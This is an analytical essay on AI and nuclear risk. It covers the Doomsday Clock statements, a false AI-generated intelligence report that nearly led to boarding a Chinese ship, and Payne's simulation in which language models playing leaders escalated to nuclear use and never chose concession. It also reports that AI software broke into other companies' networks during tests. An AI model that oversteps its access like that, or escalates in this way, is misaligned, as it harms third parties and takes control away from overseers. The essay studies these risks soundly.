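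Shapira was right about the text. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) calls for guidelines on military AI and measures against AI-designed pathogens. Its longer technology section, *Disruptive technologies* (2026), warns against depending too much on systems whose workings nobody can inspect. Neither mentions a system that escapes its makers' control. Holz's other explanation was that the Board tries to judge the past year rather than make predictions. That is less convincing because the same statement includes a paragraph on mirror life, which nobody has yet made.

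The objection also applies to the 2025 statement, although that year the Board did mention an existential threat from large language models, which it called "highly speculative". It did not say what the worst case was, and a reader would have thought it remote. This does not flatly contradict Holz's figure, because he was speaking a year later about any AI built by 2050, while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was describing one existing technology. Still, few people would call a danger highly speculative and then give it a one in ten chance.

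Holz's stronger argument for how the Board divides its attention was that AI and nuclear weapons cannot be neatly separated. He asked whether nuclear weapons or AI would have ended civilization if an AI system in command and control hallucinated an attack and launched missiles. Nuclear war is also possible now, since a few individuals can each order a launch. All the dangers require international cooperation, which governments are dismantling. He said the Board was careful to treat its concerns equally because they were "all equally a concern".

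Shapira thought AI was a unique danger. Humanity had managed to live with nuclear weapons, he said, at a risk of perhaps one percent a year, but it would get no second attempt at controlling a superintelligence. Holz "sharply" disagreed about nuclear weapons. He thought the world had survived the Cold War largely by luck, and that a three-way arms race with China would be less stable than the old one between two powers. Shapira's own estimate supports Holz's view, since a risk of one percent a year adds up to about 21 percent over the 24 years to 2050, slightly more than the top of Holz's range for uncontrolled AI. Someone who accepts both figures has good reason to worry about the two dangers equally, though that doesn't justify leaving one of them unnamed.

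By the end Shapira and Holz were not far apart on the odds, and Shapira said that at 10 or 20 percent he no longer saw a meaningful disagreement. They still differed over emphasis. If the main danger is AI feeding bad information into a nuclear crisis, governments should begin with rules for military systems, as the Board recommends. If it is loss of control, those rules would not address most of the problem, and Shapira's proposal to prepare for a pause in AI development makes more sense. Holz said he would welcome a pause but doubted it was the place to "put all our chips". The dispute over moving the Clock by one second is separate. Benjamin and Davies want the hands to show how bad things are, the sceptics think no clock can do that, and the Board mostly asks people to notice which way the hands moved.

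## What has happened since to the dangers the Board named

The Board moved the hands again on 27 January 2026, from 89 seconds to 85. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), its main complaint was that Russia, China, the United States and other major countries had grown more aggressive and nationalistic instead of heeding the last warning. Three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers had threatened to escalate during 2025, and New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, was about to expire. The Board also cited record temperatures, mirror life, the decay of American public health and AI, which was again one of many concerns.

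The Board's argument about AI had changed, though. In 2025 it had begun with the question of whether large language models could end humanity. It now began with the more ordinary problem that organisations were putting these models into critical processes although the models still "hallucinate", producing false statements as fluently as true ones. On military uses, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called logistics and planning relatively benign and worried about command and control, above all in nuclear forces. It repeated from 2025, almost word for word, that the head of Strategic Command found AI in nuclear decision support "conceivable". The Board added that even if a human always stays in the loop, "a too-heavy dependence on black-box systems could present a serious danger", meaning systems whose users can see the answer but not how the system reached it. This began to answer Lin's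 2025 question about how AI should support a decision that a human makes.

The Board also found less to encourage it. It had praised the Biden order a year earlier, and it wrote that President Trump's revocation of the order reflected "a dangerous prioritization of innovation over safety". It saw the same tendency in other major powers. The European Union's AI Act had come into force, but the American government and industry lobbyists were pressing Europe to delay or weaken it. The Board asked the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, particularly in nuclear command and control. This request was more specific than any it had made in 2025, but the Board did not suggest what the guidelines should contain.

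The Board gave fewer facts in its new statement. It no longer mentioned AI targeting in Ukraine or Gaza, and it dropped its poorly supported claim about Russia's nuclear plans. Most of the evidence for or against its warnings has come from other sources.

### Targeting and a false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

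Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how the mistake happened in two steps. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's manifest, and the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary work. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

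CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. One source said that the episode "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, went further, writing that it could have led to human extinction. For that to happen, China would have had to answer the boarding with force, and both governments would then have had to keep escalating. But Biddle was right to stress that a person supervised the software throughout. The chatbot was not connected to any weapon, and it nearly caused an armed confrontation through the decisions of people who believed it, much as the Board had warned in 2025. The Board did not foresee that this would happen in intelligence analysis, which is missing from its 2026 list of military uses. Checking a cargo manifest seems even more routine than the logistics it considered benign.

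People did check in time, so the safeguard arguably worked, but they checked late and perhaps by luck. According to CNN, different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

The danger from AI in targeting has at least become more widespread. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" force, with AI supporting everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. People outside advanced armies can use such tools too. Schuler also described how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had disrupted an Iran-linked user who was building software with Claude to track American naval forces from public data. The user gathered transponder identifiers for ships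 and aircraft, queries for commercial satellite images and information on military personnel. Armies publish too little to establish whether AI has made strikes more or less accurate overall.

### Autonomous weapons

Replicator, the American plan to field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025, fell short. The Pentagon had fielded hundreds of drones by the deadline, according to press reports at the time, and it passed the work to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The Board had therefore overestimated how fast the systems would arrive.

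The new office kept the ambition, and Hegseth's strategy has since called for AI throughout the American military. But many military drones still have a human pilot on the ground, so the number of drones alone does not show how much the machines decide. The danger has probably grown, more slowly than the Board expected in January 2025, although outsiders cannot count how many of these weapons select their own targets.

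### AI in nuclear command and control

The Board's gravest warning, about AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons, is the hardest to check because nuclear powers are unlikely to publish how much AI helps with the steps before a launch decision. None has announced that it lets AI make the decision itself.

Official positions have moved little. American commanders still say that a human will always make the final decision. China's clearest commitment is still the statement Xi affirmed with Biden in November 2024. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposed extending that commitment to every nuclear-armed state or, if a joint statement was too much to ask, having each government declare that it would not use AI in launch decisions. Russia has been the least willing to talk. Until January 2025 it refused to discuss any measure to reduce nuclear risk, including those on AI,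 unless the talks also covered Ukraine, according to Asia Research Institute's *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t*. The essay expressed hope that Trump's contacts with Vladimir Putin might change this.

Late in 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. More than 100 states supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Their opposition suggests that the two largest nuclear powers do not want other countries writing rules for their command systems, though it does not mean they plan to let machines make launch decisions.

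The public evidence is too thin to say whether this danger has grown or shrunk since January 2025, though those who believe it is growing may be right. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders who met at the Vatican in July 2026 warned that AI was rapidly eroding human control over existential decisions. It is easier to study how AI models and people behave in made-up crises.

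### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a scholar at King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

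Both sides moved at the same time on every turn. Each model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match. There were 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number to measure escalation, but the models were given only verbal descriptions. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told that the change was unintended.

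The table shows how often each model reached Payne's nuclear thresholds. His percentages correspond to 14 appearances per model, counting both sides of the game each model played against itself.

| Model | Battlefield nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic strikes or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 (86%) | 9 of 14 (64%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 (79%) | 4 of 14 (29%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |
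| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 (64%) | 5 of 14 (36%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |

The first column may slightly overstate actual use, because threats of strategic strikes rank above battlefield use on Payne's scale. A model could therefore cross the lower threshold with a threat alone. His 95 percent figure, which is easier to misread, is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals such as alerts and demonstrations. It does not measure how often they used the weapons.

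Only one of the three all-out wars was deliberate. Gemini chose it by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, and accidents escalated both to all-out war. A footnote in the paper still describes one of these wars as GPT-5.2's choice. Critics on the forum LessWrong objected, in *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, that accidents could only escalate a conflict and began only after a game had reached the nuclear levels. The objection is a good reason to ignore the count of all-out wars, but it matters less for the other results because GPT-5.2's own choices in those two games were already extreme.

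Two results are harder to explain away. No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, not even a minimal concession, however badly it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of choices. GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. It crossed the battlefield threshold every time and won 75 percent of its games, whereas without a deadline it crossed the threshold in 17 percent of its appearances and lost every game.

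There are many reasons not to read this as a forecast. The models played leaders with full authority, whereas generals talk about using AI as an adviser. Nobody could die, and winning meant gaining territory or standing. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the story. He had no human players for comparison, although he cites Lamparth and colleagues, who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Developers have since released stronger models than the three he used.

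The deadline result is still useful to anyone testing a decision-support system. An army that had tried GPT-5.2 only in open-ended exercises would have judged it cautious. Chatham House raised a similar concern that a system trained on peacetime data may be unreliable in a crisis, when people most need it.

Payne's games are also relevant to an old argument for automation. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, because an enemy may find a threat more credible if humans have less control over whether to carry it out. Payne traces this idea to their earlier experiments. A more credible threat might deter a war, but reducing human control would also leave less chance of stopping a launch that began with a false alarm. In Payne's games, threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to give way, and conflicts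 sped up when both sides were highly credible. Those opponents were language models, so the results do not refute Schwartz and Horowitz, but they suggest that their proposal could work badly if both sides adopt it.

### Could today's AI help start a nuclear war?

By September 2026, public attention had turned to loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their software had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during routine tests, Biddle reported. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The break-ins make the Board's 2025 phrase "highly speculative" look too dismissive, because the systems did serious things their makers had not intended. But these systems are still far from being impossible to stop.

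Holz spoke more forcefully that month than the Board had in either statement. He called AI an extremely urgent threat and compared its power to that of the atom, according to 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026), a Chinese news article that drew on an American report of 25 September. Asked about researchers who put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent, he was glad that the world could finally start discussing such risks. He gave no figure of his own in this account.

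Biddle thought the panic over rogue AI was distracting people from the Chinese ship. Lin, who had presented the technology section of the 2025 statement, made a related case with the psychologist Paul Slovic in the Bulletin on 2 October. In *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), they argued that current AI could help cause a nuclear war while people were nominally in charge, even if it never launched a weapon, recommended a strike or intended any harm.

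They began with weaknesses in human judgment. People rely on feelings to recognise danger, but feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims, an effect they call psychic numbing. Attention is also narrow, so in a crisis a leader can easily picture saving troops or stopping an attack, while ruined harvests and mass starvation years later stay vague.

Their main evidence was a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran, in which a nuclear strike on a major city would end the fighting sooner and spare American troops. Among those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to continuing the war. Among those told it would kill 2 million, support was only four points lower, at 27.6 percent.

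The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40 percent, mostly for the smaller strike, which would kill 100,000 people but looked moderate by comparison. Participants saw explicit casualty figures, so more accurate information would not have prevented this. The finding bears directly on software that drafts options for a president. Slovic and Lin noted that the Pentagon was reviewing how to offer the president more nuclear options in a crisis, and a longer list could make some of them look reasonable beside the others.

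With AI, these weaknesses can take effect faster. Slovic and Lin warned that it could accelerate escalation spirals, giving the example of a military exercise in which AI correctly detects an adversary's mobile missile launchers on the move. A worried official sees the movement as possible preparation for something worse. Suppose the official then raises the alert level, and the adversary's software correctly detects the change. Each side would then have an accurate report that seems to confirm its fears, and less time than before to find out why the other acted.

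The last mechanism is the amount of information. Leaders can receive warnings, images and interpretations faster than they can digest them, and some will be false or lack context. In earlier work, Slovic and Lin argued that extreme decisions outside anyone's experience call for slow, deliberate thinking. Large amounts of urgent material instead push people back to their gut feelings.

The experiment is good evidence about numbing, but it surveyed members of the public and did not involve AI, so it cannot show how much a particular decision-support system would change a president's choice. The false report about the ship is better evidence that AI output can prompt a military to act. But that information was false, and Slovic and Lin's more original point is that true information can be dangerous too.

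Others think the fear is overdone. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the defence writer Peter W. Singer wrote that the good news was that AI would not start a nuclear war "anytime soon". His title is close to Slovic and Lin's view, since they also locate the weakness in people. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, argued more positively that AI could help leaders understand how a conflict might escalate. He too insisted that responsible governments could not give a computer the decision to use nuclear weapons.

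The best case for AI support can draw on Slovic and Lin's experiment, in which showing two options side by side cut support for the deadlier strike from 27.6 to 5.1 percent. This suggests that the layout of a briefing can restrain people as well as mislead them. Software could always show the long-term consequences of each nuclear option beside a non-nuclear alternative, which frightened staff might forget to do. It could also list innocent explanations for moving launchers and trace a claim to its source before anyone acts on it. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials traced the claim by hand and did so late.

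This is a strong case for a tool that makes people stop and check. Even that tool would need testing on people under pressure, because the side-by-side comparison also made the smaller strike more popular, which a designer might not have predicted. It is also not clear that armies want this kind of tool most. Hegseth's strategy includes a project to turn intelligence into military capability faster, and a system built for speed could remove the pause in which someone asks where a report came from.

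### International rules

Negotiations on autonomous weapons have been slow. A UN group of governmental experts in Geneva has been working on a text, but the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

The United States and China have agreed to set up a dialogue on "superintelligence", according to 凤凰网. This is closer to what the Board requested in January 2026, but Russia is not part of the talks, and the article does not say whether they will cover military AI or nuclear command and control.

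The lack of rules has probably become more dangerous, because armies are adopting AI quickly and governments have not yet agreed on a text. Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover the Special Operations analyst's chatbot, because it wrote a report and people decided what to do about it.
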